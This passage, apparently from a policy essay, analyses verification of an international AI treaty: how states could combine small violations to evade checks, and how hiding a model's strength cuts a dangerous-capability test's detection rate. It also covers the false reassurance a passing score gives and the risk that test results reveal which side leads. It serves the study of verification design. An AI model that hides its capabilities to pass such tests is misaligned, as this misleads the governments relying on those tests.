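Multiplying probabilities across checks works only when the checks could catch the same violation. Baker and colleagues point out that when a state can choose how to cheat, the weakest check matters most. They also note that a state might combine small violations, using some unreported time in its declared data centres and some hidden chips elsewhere, with neither large enough to stand out.

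All these evasion rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. IFP proposes a contest that could help measure them. Teams would each run a small group of chips, sign mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The results would be more informative than a designer's opinion of the system, though a state would have more money and time to spend on cheating than the contestants.

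### False reassurance

A government can know a model's exact score and still misjudge the danger. Baker and colleagues stress that checking compliance with a rule, such as a maximum score, does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. A passing score may do harm if a rival government stops looking for threats elsewhere because of it.

The rival in the earlier example sees a 10 per cent chance that the declared model is over the threshold and an independent 10 per cent chance that an undeclared one is, so its total doubt, the chance that at least one is over, is 19 per cent. A search that would detect half of all undeclared models lowers this to 14.7 per cent if it finds nothing. If the rival gives up the search in exchange for the right to test the declared model, a pass on an honest test lowers its doubt to 12 per cent, slightly better than the search. But if the inspected state has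 hidden enough of the model's strength to cut the test's chance of catching a model over the threshold to 20 per cent, a pass should lower the rival's doubt only to 17.7 per cent. Unaware of this, the rival would believe that it had made a good bargain, although it would have been better off searching.

An agreement can reduce this danger by protecting each side's freedom to gather its own evidence. MIRI's draft adopts a promise from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of verification. The draft also expects the United States and China to run independent checks alongside those of the treaty's technical body. Governments would have to keep funding those checks even after years of reassuring certificates, when they would be tempted to cut them.

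### Revealing who is ahead

An accurate test can also undermine an agreement by revealing which state is ahead. Even if inspectors report only that a state's model is above the threshold, a rival that knows its own best model is below it learns that it is behind. The rival may then race to catch up or attack while it still can. If the leading state learns from a matching inspection that its rival is well behind, it may decide that it can safely break the agreement. Asia Society warns that concerns about relative advantage could burden the talks between Washington and Beijing.

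Both countries already know something about the gap between them. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind, and IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by about eight months. Inspectors would add the most information about models that companies have not released, because these estimates are weakest there.

Better information can calm one side and alarm the other. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was ahead, which relieved US officials. That October, the US government made its superiority public, and some historians think this disclosure contributed to Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

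MIRI's draft would give governments only summaries of test results, and no access to each other's models without the owner's permission. But it would also give the US and Chinese governments information about declared training runs, which could reveal much of what those restrictions withhold. The limit on computing power offers better protection. If both countries' new models have to stay below the same cap, the gap between them is likely to be smaller, and a leaked score gives the weaker side less reason to attack. Under a test-triggered pause, a rival may learn from the first failed test that it has already fallen behind.
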